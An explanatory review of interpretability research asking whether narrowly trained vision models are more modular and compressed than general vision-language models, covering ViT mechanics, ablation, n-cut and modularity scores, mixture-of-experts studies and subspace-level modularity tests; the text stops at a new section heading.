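# Modularity and compression in specialised vision models and general vision-language models

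## The models being compared and the claim about them

A computer vision model is a neural network that takes an image as a grid of numbers and, through a long series of multiplications and additions, produces an output such as the name of an object, an outline around each pedestrian, or a written answer to a question. Some vision models do a single job, while others are used for hundreds, and many of these general models also handle text. One claim is that the specialised models are more modular, meaning that separable parts do different jobs, and more compressed, meaning that less of the original image survives in their internal processing.

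### One image inside a vision transformer

Most of the models below use the vision transformer, or ViT. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced this design. A ViT first cuts an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a colour photograph 224 pixels on each side has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total, and cutting it into 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches.

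The network multiplies the numbers in each patch by a table of learned weights to produce a new list of numbers, called a vector. In the ViT-Base version, each vector has 768 entries. The network adds another learned vector to each one to mark the patch's position in the picture, and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the start of the sequence.

These 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, the network computes for each vector a weighted mixture of all the others, so that the vector for the patch containing the turtle's head can include information from the patches containing its shell. In the other step, a small network transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. After the last layer, the classification token's vector represents the whole image, and a final component (the classification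 head) converts it into one score per category.

Training sets ViT-Base's 86 million weights, which then stay the same for every image. The numbers the network computes from a particular image are activations. The list of activations at a given layer is an activation vector, usually called the network's representation of the image at that layer. (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reserves "representation" for the result of a further change of coordinates, but the looser usage is common.) A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of the vector, such as entry 412 out of 768, and is the same coordinate for every image.

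A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of the field. The prevailing hypothesis is that a model contains many more features than neurons, arranged as nearly perpendicular directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. If "fur" were 0.6 of neuron 12 plus 0.8 of neuron 500, the amount of fur in an image would be 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's, and neither neuron alone would represent fur. Joshi and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling any subspace (any set of directions) a feature and leaving it to later evidence whether it means anything. Other researchers count something as a feature only if it is meaningful.

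*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives examples of real features, drawn from about 6,600 that were labelled by hand across all the layers of three ViTs. Features for colours and lines dominate the early layers, and features for parts of objects dominate the later ones. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but not when a boundary between patches splits the same corner. A feature in a deeper layer responds to the foreheads of various animals.

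To find out what a part of a network does, researchers switch it off and see what breaks. This is ablation. They may delete a neuron's weights, or hold a feature at its median value over many images. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, put a number on the damage. Write L for the loss, the measure of error that training drives down. The ablation score of a component g is then

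s(g) = | average of ( L with g intact − L with g removed ) |

where the average runs over examples of one chosen task. A neuron with a large score on turtles and a score near zero on traffic lights matters for turtles and hardly at all for traffic lights.

Ablation is stronger evidence than decoding. Decoding shows that a researcher can read "turtle" off a layer's activations, but the network might never use that information. However, Joshi and colleagues point out that an ablation establishes an effect only for the inputs tested and the kind of ablation chosen, and doesn't establish that the function is located only in the ablated component.

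### From one task to any question

The narrowest models do one task. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Vision Generalist Model* that the task determines even the form of the output. A classifier gives a category, a detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. Michaud and colleagues give the vision system of a self-driving car as an example of a model that can learn its task without training on a wide range of text. They also observe that most domain-specific models today are general models with some extra training, which makes the word "narrow" ambiguous. A tumour detector built that way may retain most of a general model's representation.

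The next model is the supervised ImageNet classifier. The standard version of ImageNet contains 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. During training, the network scores each photograph against all 1,000 categories, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct one. This objective rewards the network for recording the turtle's pose or the colour of the sand only where they help distinguish the turtle from the other 999 categories.

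DINOv2 and DINOv3, from Meta, are foundation models, trained on broad data for reuse on many tasks. They learn from unlabelled images alone. Two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", process different crops of the same picture, and the student, which may receive only a small crop, is trained to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A second objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's vectors for them. The training recipe in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) also includes a small term that encourages the vectors in each batch to spread out evenly through the available space, so this family is trained directly against at least one kind of compression.

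CLIP, the best known of the language-supervised encoders, learns from captions. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an image into vectors. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and used them to train an image encoder and a text encoder together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, training raises the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own caption, and lowers it for the billion or so wrong pairings. CLIP can then classify an image without further training. One encodes labels such as "mud turtle" and "traffic light" and picks the one whose vector is closer to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of an older supervised network, ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's training examples.

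Google's SigLIP is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not, rather than to pick out the match from a batch. Its successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), adds a captioning objective from the start of training and DINO-style objectives for the last fifth, so comparisons between "caption-trained" and "image-only" models need to account for which version of SigLIP they use.

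Unlike these encoders, a full vision-language model (VLM) generates text, taking both images and text as input. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one. A SigLIP 2 encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connecting network (a projector, or "merger") converts them into the format of word vectors, and a language model processes them alongside the words of the question. The largest version has 235 billion parameters (weights and other learned numbers), about 400 million of them in the encoder. The developers first trained only the connector, then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion tokens, the units into which such models divide text and images.

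The older LLaVA-1.5 follows the same design with a CLIP encoder, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). A finding about CLIP therefore applies to one component of LLaVA-1.5 and may have little bearing on its language model. Some papers call CLIP itself a VLM, which obscures the difference between the encoder and the full model.

The parts don't always have such clear origins. *Penguin-VL* (2026) keeps the three-part plan but starts its vision encoder from the weights of a text-only language model. "Native" VLMs have no separate vision encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called NEO-ov. Two simple filtering layers turn each 32-by-32-pixel region of an image into one vector, and a single network processes these vectors together with the words. The model learns by predicting the next piece of text. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) uses "native" more loosely.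 It describes Qwen3.5, which has a vision encoder, as natively trained because the model learned from mixed text, images and video.

### Several differences at once

The models differ in more than how specialised or general they are. Compared with a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, the full DINOv3 has a different training objective, more than a thousand times as many training images, and nearly eighty times as many parameters. A VLM also adds a new kind of input and a new kind of output. If the most specialised and most general models turn out to differ internally, any of these changes could be the reason.

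Researchers can remove some of the differences between the models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised ViTs with DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. It roughly controls for size by comparing ViT-Base versions of all four foundation models with a supervised ViT-Base, but the training data and objectives still vary. Siméoni and colleagues also trained their smaller DINOv3 models to imitate the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The training data overlap too, since one in ten DINOv3 training batches consists only of ImageNet photographs, without their labels.

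The ImageNet classifier is also an odd example of a narrow model, because its categories range from mud turtles to traffic lights. Even after merging closely related categories, Colin and colleagues count 559 broader classes. A model that inspects welds handles a far narrower range of images. Supervised training can use large datasets too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, also trained ViTs on 303 million labelled images in 18,000 categories. Comparisons use the ImageNet classifier because it is available and well studied. Findings about it may hold more strongly for a truly narrow model, or not at all.

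"Specialised" can also describe a model's architecture. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) uses the term for models whose design builds in assumptions about their data. Convolutional networks, the older standard in vision, apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they treat an object the same way wherever it appears. A ViT has much less of this built in. By that standard, a convolutional network is more specialised than a ViT even if the convolutional network was trained on everything and the ViT only on welds. The claim here is about training, so the models being compared should have the same architecture.

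### What "modular" and "compressed" refer to

Diao and colleagues use "modular" to mean that engineers assembled Qwen3-VL and LLaVA from an encoder, a connector and a language model. A model can be modular in this sense whether or not its language model's ability to count objects is separate from its ability to name colours.

A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. It is functionally modular if ablating one part removes one ability and leaves the others intact. Neither property guarantees the other. Two sparsely connected groups might both contribute to every task, and a densely connected network might still use different neurons for different tasks. The claim about narrow models concerns these two properties, not which components a system is built from.

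"Compression" is easier to misread, because engineers mostly use the word for shrinking a model. Pruning deletes weights or neurons, quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. All of these make a smaller file, but a quantised network may produce almost the same activation vectors as the original, in which case its representation is no more compressed than before. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* uses the word in another sense, for the connector's merging of four neighbouring image vectors into one.

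A compressed representation has few independent dimensions or keeps little of the information in the image. Vector length doesn't measure this, because a ViT-Base produces 768 numbers per patch whether it learned from ImageNet labels or from captions, and its representations may use more or less of that capacity. Diao and colleagues argue that CLIP and SigLIP encoders discard texture and fine spatial structure because their training rewards matching a caption. They offer this as a reason for building native models and don't measure it, but it is a reason not to assume that broad training preserves everything.

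### The two claims

The modularity claim is that a vision model trained for a narrow job divides its work among separable parts more cleanly than a general model does. The claim is awkward to apply to a network that only detects cracks in concrete. Such a network has one job, so its separable functions would have to be subtasks, such as finding edges or analysing texture.

According to the compression claim, the narrow model's representations have fewer independent dimensions, or keep less information about the image, than a general model's. The intuition is that a model that must answer any question about a photograph can't discard much information, while one that only names the main object can. This claim could be true even if the modularity claim is false. A network would be compressed but not modular if it encoded everything it needs in a few dimensions and every neuron took part in every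 function.

An ideal test would keep the architecture, size, objective and number of images the same and vary only the range of tasks. Comparisons between models that different companies trained for their own purposes fall well short of that.

Researchers are interested in the question largely because of safety. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities than general ones, and may be easier to understand and verify. Hospitals and car makers are already adopting general vision models, and Colin and colleagues note that users in these settings often need to know what the model is responding to. If narrow models were more modular, an inspector could examine one function at a time or delete unwanted ones. If they were more compressed, the inspector would have fewer directions to examine.

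## Modularity in connections and modularity in function

Researchers can measure structural modularity from a network's weights alone. Functional modularity is harder to measure because it requires testing the network on tasks and usually deliberately damaging part of it. In practice, the two measures often give different results.

### Two scores for grouped connections

Both standard scores treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as edges. For example, a network of six neurons might consist of two triangles, with neurons 1, 2 and 3 all connected to one another in the first and neurons 4, 5 and 6 in the second, plus an edge between 3 and 4 that joins them. This graph has seven edges, each of weight 1, and the obvious grouping makes each triangle a group.

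The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each group's connection weight leaves the group:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of edges leaving the group ÷ volume of the group)

A group's volume is the sum of the connection weights at all its neurons, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. Each triangle has two neurons with two connections and one with three, so its volume is 7. One edge leaves each triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, about 0.29. Lower scores mean more modular connections. If neurons 3 and 4 swapped groups, five edges would cross the boundary and the n-cut would rise to 10/7, about 1.43.

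Newman's Q compares the weight inside the groups with the weight that random wiring would put there:

Q = sum over groups of (weight inside the group ÷ total weight − (volume of the group ÷ twice the total weight)²)

Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and 7 of the 14 edge ends. If the ends were paired at random, about a quarter of the edges would fall inside each triangle, so Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. A higher Q means the grouping is more modular, and two equal groups can score at most 0.5. Swapping neurons 3 and 4 between the groups would lower Q to about −0.21.

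Unlike Q, the n-cut has no built-in random baseline. With 12 equal groups and connections unrelated to the grouping, 11/12 of each group's connection weight would go to other groups, so the n-cut would be about 11. Dividing an n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's weight that goes to other groups, which is easier to interpret.

### Trained weights against shuffled weights

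*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applies the n-cut to image classifiers by treating each network as a graph. In fully connected networks, the points are neurons, and the strength of the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, the points are channels. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image, and the strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the small grid of weights that connects them. The graph omits the sign of each weight and what each neuron responds to.

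They then searched for 12 groups with a low n-cut. Finding the best grouping is impractical, so they used spectral clustering, which gives each neuron coordinates that put strongly connected neurons close together, then groups nearby neurons.

If a network has a few large weights and many near zero, some groups of neurons will be easy to cut apart even when the weights are in random positions, so a low score doesn't show that training organised the network. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled copies, and compared their scores with the original's. A network that scores lower than its shuffled copies has an unusually modular arrangement of weights, which the sizes of the weights can't explain.

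Small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were slightly more modular than all 50 of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 10.02, against 10.17 for the shuffles. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruning, which here removed 90% of the weights, widened the gap to 8.35 against 9.25. Convolutional networks were less consistent. A version of VGG, an older convolutional design, had an n-cut of 8.19 when trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, while its shuffles averaged 3.82, so its weights were far less modular than chance. It was reliably more modular than its shuffles only when training combined dropout with pruning.

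Six larger networks, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The table shows the approximate share of weight leaving each group, calculated from the networks' n-cuts.

| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled (mean) | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
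| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% | 71% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 53% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

The differences are statistically reliable but small. Inception-V3 looks the most modular, but its shuffled copies score almost the same, and Filan and colleagues attribute its low n-cut to its architecture. In VGG-16, nearly two thirds of a group's weight goes to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, called its small trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In those networks, about half of each group's weight went to other groups.

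Filan and colleagues also looked for the cause of this modularity by training networks on random images with random labels. Networks that memorised the labels were more modular than shuffled versions of themselves, but networks that failed to learn them were not. So the modularity comes with learning, and gradient updates alone don't produce it.

Modularity also depended on the kind of task. In one experiment, networks saw images of two digits side by side. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, networks that had to add two different digits were more modular than networks for which both halves always showed the same digit. The adding task has parts that a network can work on separately. Giving a network two unrelated tasks didn't increase modularity in the same way. Pruned networks trained both to recognise digits and to count vertical lines had an average n-cut of 7.96, between the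 8.88 of networks trained only on digits and the 7.36 of those trained only on lines. A lower n-cut means a more modular network, so if each task had taken over its own region, the combined networks should have scored lower than both. The line-counting images were artificial, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that training on a broader task produces more modular wiring.

These results are from 2021 and cover only non-transformer image classifiers. In much of the later work, researchers try to produce modular connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, pointed out that ordinary training doesn't favour keeping related neurons together, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the error. Their method penalises long connections, which brains also have to limit. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends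 the approach to networks that learn by trial and error.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a different penalty, modelled on noise in biological neurons. Under this penalty, small networks that had to compute four independent nonlinear functions developed four groups of connections. A linear network that only had to copy four inputs to four outputs didn't, although its task was just as separable. So a penalty that favours modules doesn't always produce them, even when the task is separable.

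### What counts as a separate function

Suppose that ablating group A of a network's neurons lowers its accuracy on faces from 90% to 50% and leaves its accuracy on cars at 90%. Group A might be responsible for faces, or faces might be the harder task, so that any damage of that size would show up there first. Ablating a different group, B, can distinguish these explanations. If accuracy on cars falls sharply and accuracy on faces stays at 90%, difficulty can't explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuroscientists developed the test for it for patients with brain injuries.

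The test has limits. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, note that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can mislead about causes. They also list other properties one might expect of a module, such as responding only to certain kinds of input and having restricted access to information elsewhere in the network. A part could have one of these properties without the others.

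Specialisation in real networks also tends to be a matter of degree. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a text-only model. In every domain tested, ablating the neurons associated with that domain reduced accuracy more than ablating neurons associated with other domains. This held whether the researchers set the neurons to zero, to their average value, or to the values they would take on a contrasting input. This is good evidence of specialisation, but a strict double dissociation would also require each ablation to leave the other abilities nearly intact.

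### Testing the clusters for function

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters like those in the n-cut experiments have specialised functions. They clustered neurons by weights or by correlated activations, split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

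The researchers first ablated each cluster and recorded the drop in accuracy. In VGG-16, ablating a cluster reduced accuracy more on average than ablating a random set, with every clustering method they used. In ResNet-18, an unusually large number of clusters were highly important, but the average cluster mattered slightly less than a random set.

They then tested whether ablating a cluster hurt some categories more than others by measuring the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit category. The gap should be wide if, for example, one cluster handled dogs and another handled vehicles. The gaps were mostly no wider than when random sets were ablated, and in VGG-16 they were narrower.

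Another test used feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it activates the chosen neurons as strongly as possible. A single image could usually activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random set of neurons, especially in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that neurons in a cluster tend to respond to related visual properties. However, the network was generally no more confident when classifying these images than when classifying images made from random sets.

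These are supervised classifiers, the usual stand-ins for specialised models, and their clusters don't correspond to the categories they were trained to recognise. The clusters might still specialise in other ways, such as by texture or shape, but measuring accuracy on object categories wouldn't reveal that.

### Similar inputs, different effects

Two neurons could be said to share a function if the same things activate them, or if they have the same effect on the model's answer. Two neurons might both respond to wheels, but one raises the score for "bus" and the other for "bicycle", so they share a function only in the first sense. Another neuron might respond to turtle shells and a fourth to sand, but both raise the score for "turtle", so they share a function only in the second sense.

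Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared these ways of grouping in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer and looked for the grouping with the highest Q, using similarities in place of connection weights. Their measures included "upstream" ones, such as whether two neurons' activations rise and fall together across images, and "downstream" ones, such as whether changing the two neurons has similar effects on the output.

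The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Grouping neurons by what they respond to may therefore reveal modules that don't appear when the same network's neurons are grouped by their effect on the answer.

Lange and colleagues had also expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than any other setting they tried. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could fill in when dropout removed another. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made connections more modular in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, some of the best modularity scores reflect duplicated neurons rather than a division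 of work between groups.

All of these methods assign whole neurons to groups. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that functions can be separate even when they share neurons, because each function may occupy its own subspace.

### When structure does produce specialisation

Béna and Goodman built a network with two structural modules, known in advance, and varied how strongly the modules were connected to each other. Each module had 25 neurons, all connected to one another. In the basic version, each module saw one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). A module could do its part by recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

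If a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists, then Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Q has its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between the modules, and falls to 0 when every possible connection between them exists.

The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small additional network to read each digit from each module's activations. They ablated one module at a time and checked how well the digits could still be recovered. They also held one digit fixed while varying the other, to see which digit a module's activations followed. By all three measures, specialisation was weak even with Q above 0.4, and it rose sharply only when Q came close to its maximum. By the formula, Q = 0.4 still allows about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, far more than are needed to send one bit, and information about both digits passed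 through them.

Béna and Goodman then varied the rest of the setup to find out what makes modules specialise. One condition for specialisation was a separable environment. When the two digits were often the same, recognising one revealed a lot about the other, and specialisation fell. Specialisation was stronger when the two modules received letters from different sets. Photographs contain many correlations like the one between the digits, since a horse is more likely than a car to have a green background.

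The other condition was scarce resources, with modules specialising more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared around the point where one module was too small to recognise both. A bottleneck of five neurons before the output also increased specialisation. Specialisation changed over time too, dropping as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate.

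The network is tiny compared with any practical vision model, so the thresholds won't carry over, but the conditions are still useful for thinking about specialised models. A narrow job may have fewer separable subtasks than a broad one, which would make modules less likely, but a small network built for that job may be short of capacity, which would make them more likely. On this account, there would be little reason to expect modules in a large network trained only to find cracks in concrete, because it would have few subtasks and plenty of spare neurons.

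In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that scarcity played a similar role in networks with no built-in modules. They trained small networks to compute five arithmetic rules at once, such as a + b and ab, and added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They measured how much each weight mattered to each rule. Keeping only the weights that mattered most for one rule preserved most of the network's accuracy on that rule and reduced it on the others. The results were similar when the inputs were pictures of digits.

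The rules separated mostly in the later layers. The deepest of the three hidden layers had a median score of 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, where the score measures how far each weight's influence is concentrated on particular rules. The first layer stayed largely shared. Each rule had its own set of outputs, which may make separation easier near the end of the network. Stronger penalties also concentrated the variation in activations into fewer directions, so the penalty caused both modularity and one form of compression in these networks. An engineer could apply the penalty to a narrow model or a broad one.

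### Neurons that fire together

Parts of a model that become active together are easy to group, but the groups are not necessarily modules. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether they are in language models with about a billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads. Xu grouped heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs, ablated one group in each model, and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size.

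In two ordinary models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, the groups passed. Ablating ten heads in OLMo cut its next-word prediction accuracy on natural text from 28% to 10%, while ablating random sets of ten slightly reduced its average error. The choice of measure mattered in Pythia, where ablating a group of nine heads barely changed the average error but lowered accuracy from 28% to 21%.

The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each input. Xu found no useful grouping until he separated the inputs by the experts they were sent to. He then found a group of 22 heads that was statistically well above chance. The heads were active together, but on balance they made predictions worse. Ablating them reduced the model's error by 0.65 on the inputs used to find the group and by 1.25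 on the others, while ablating random groups reduced it by 0.08 and 0.20.

The ablation score that Michaud and colleagues use takes the absolute value of the change in error, so it does not distinguish groups whose removal helps from groups whose removal hurts.

### Vision models with built-in experts

Mixture-of-experts models look like the best case for functional modularity, because their designers build in separate parts. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained convolutional versions on 100,000 unlabelled photographs. Three shared blocks processed every image, and a router then sent it to two experts out of 4, 8 or 16, depending on the model. The total number of parameters stayed about the same, so models with more experts had smaller ones.

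The router sent mainly animals to some experts and mainly vehicles to others, for example, which suggested that the experts specialised in categories. But an expert may respond most strongly to something else about the images it receives. Tangtartharakul and Storrs bypassed the router and sent every image through every expert. One expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs happened to share.

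They also compared the experts' responses with 66 properties derived from human judgements of similarity, such as "metallic" and "animal-related". In the four-expert model, these properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the router's preferences, but only 13% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. A division between living things and mostly artificial objects recurred across ten separately trained copies of the model. Even so, the experts were about equally good at telling categories apart, including categories they rarely received.

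Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided an ordinary layer into competing blocks of neurons and, for each image, kept only the block with the strongest activation. Training rewarded choosing one block clearly for each image and using all blocks about equally across images, without using the category labels to assign images. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Related categories, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same block about three times as often as expected by chance. Training the weights to form clusters, the approach that follows from the n-cut, lowered accuracy and produced no such specialisation.

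This is better evidence that competition can assign categories to modules than that each module performs a distinct function. A block that receives most of the dog images might be responding to fur, much as the apparent deer expert was responding to grain. The competing blocks do have to work without one another, because the network switches off all but one. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept every block active during training, the blocks still developed preferences for different categories, but they depended on one another and did not work well alone.

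## Modules made of neurons and modules made of directions

Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, a and b, and its later steps use a for one task and b for another. Its two neurons have these activations:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2

If a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are about 2.83 and 1.41. The later steps add the two activations to recover a and subtract the second from the first to recover b, dividing each result by √2. If a researcher ablates neuron 1 by setting it to zero, these steps give a = 1 and b = −1. Ablating neuron 2 instead gives 2 for both, so ablating either neuron harms both tasks.

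If we plot the two activations as a point and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the point's coordinates on the new axes are exactly a and b. Removing the part of the vector along the a axis leaves activations of 0.71 and −0.71, from which the later steps compute a = 0 and b = 1, so the first task fails and the second is unharmed. Removing the part along the b axis does the reverse. The network therefore has two completely separate modules, each of which is a direction that involves both neurons.

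### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla turn this idea into a test in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a layer's activation vector h, which has D entries, by a D-by-D table of numbers Q, and cut the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block is for what function A needs, the second is for what function B needs, and the third, the residual subspace, is for everything else. A real layer represents much more than two functions, and without the residual subspace, the rest would have to go into A's or B's block or be discarded. To ablate a block, the researchers set its entries to zero and apply the inverse of Q, which turns the result back into ordinary activations.

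The three levels place progressively looser restrictions on Q. At the unit level Q can only reorder neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons, like the clusters that Filan and colleagues looked for. At the orthogonal level it can rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles. The two-neuron network above fails at the unit level but passes at the orthogonal level. At the linear level Q can be any invertible table, so it can also stretch and shear the space.

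The linear level matters when two functions use directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose neuron 1 = a + 0.8b and neuron 2 = 0.6b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are 3.8 and 0.6. Later steps get b from neuron 2 alone, and get a by subtracting 4/3 of neuron 2 from neuron 1. Ablating neuron 2 removes b, but it also changes the value they get for a from 3 to 3.8. No rotation can prevent both a from leaking into b and b from leaking into a. A linear map can prevent both, because it can use a and b as coordinates. Setting b to zero in those coordinates leaves activations of 3 and 0, so a is still 3.

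A map with unlimited shearing could pull apart directions that are almost identical. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the map's condition number, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector divided by the smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the map in the last example has a condition number of 3.

A block can have dozens of dimensions and need not correspond to a single meaningful feature of the kind sparse autoencoders look for. The test is also separate from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

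### Training the map and scoring the result

Saha and colleagues train Q with a "task-sufficiency" objective when the network has known tasks. One linear readout has to perform task A from block z_A alone, another has to perform task B from z_B alone, and training adjusts Q and both readouts to reduce the total error. For image encoders, they use a contrastive objective, which needs pairs of images instead of tasks.

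They score an ablation with the double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Here Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task an ablation targets, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two targeted drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops.

In one of their experiments, they trained ten small networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a cue for which to report. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on each. Ablating the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour block cut it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, and the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing would be right half the time, so the highest index one could expect here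 is about 0.37.

Only the linear level gave this result. Sets of neurons and rotated subspaces both scored close to zero at every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The separation was incomplete, since ablating the residual lowered accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, which means some of what the networks needed was shared.

In the same networks, a standard regression method found one direction that predicted the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77) and a nearly perpendicular one that predicted colour (R² = 0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a researcher has to ablate a direction, not just decode from it, to test whether the network relies on it.

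### Eleven tasks in one network

The main experiment used recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the network at each time step. Each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. The two versions used different activation functions, which convert a neuron's total input into its activation. One used softplus, which always gives a positive number, and the other used tanh, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Both reached more than 95% accuracy on every task.

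Saha and colleagues focused on two tasks that share no computation. The network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus in one task and report the stronger of two stimuli in the other. Based on how much each neuron's activation varied during each task, 74% of the neurons in the softplus networks specialised in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded from this difference that tanh networks lack modular structure.

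Ablation gave a different answer:

| Activation function | Unit level | Orthogonal level | Linear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks had modules at every level. Since a response in a random direction would count as correct about a fifth of the time, their scores are close to the practical maximum. In the tanh networks, choosing neurons by their variation gave an index of zero, and a more thorough search over sets of neurons reached only 0.08. The same activations showed clear modules under rotations and linear maps.

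Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) had already reported in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that tanh networks contain clusters that are "simply not aligned to unit axes". Their explanation is that computations that would interfere with one another need perpendicular subspaces. If activations can't be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when no neuron is active in both, as with (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1). If negative values are allowed, patterns can be perpendicular even when they share neurons, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). Non-negative activations, combined with a penalty on total activity, therefore tend to make modules use separate neurons.

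The modules in these networks more often handled steps of a task than whole tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues ablated one cluster of neurons, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Networks almost ten times larger still reused the same mechanisms across tasks, so limited size wasn't the reason for sharing. A network trained on a single task also used one mechanism both to remember a direction and to respond in it, so a narrow task with several steps doesn't necessarily produce a module for each step.

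### When neurons are the right units

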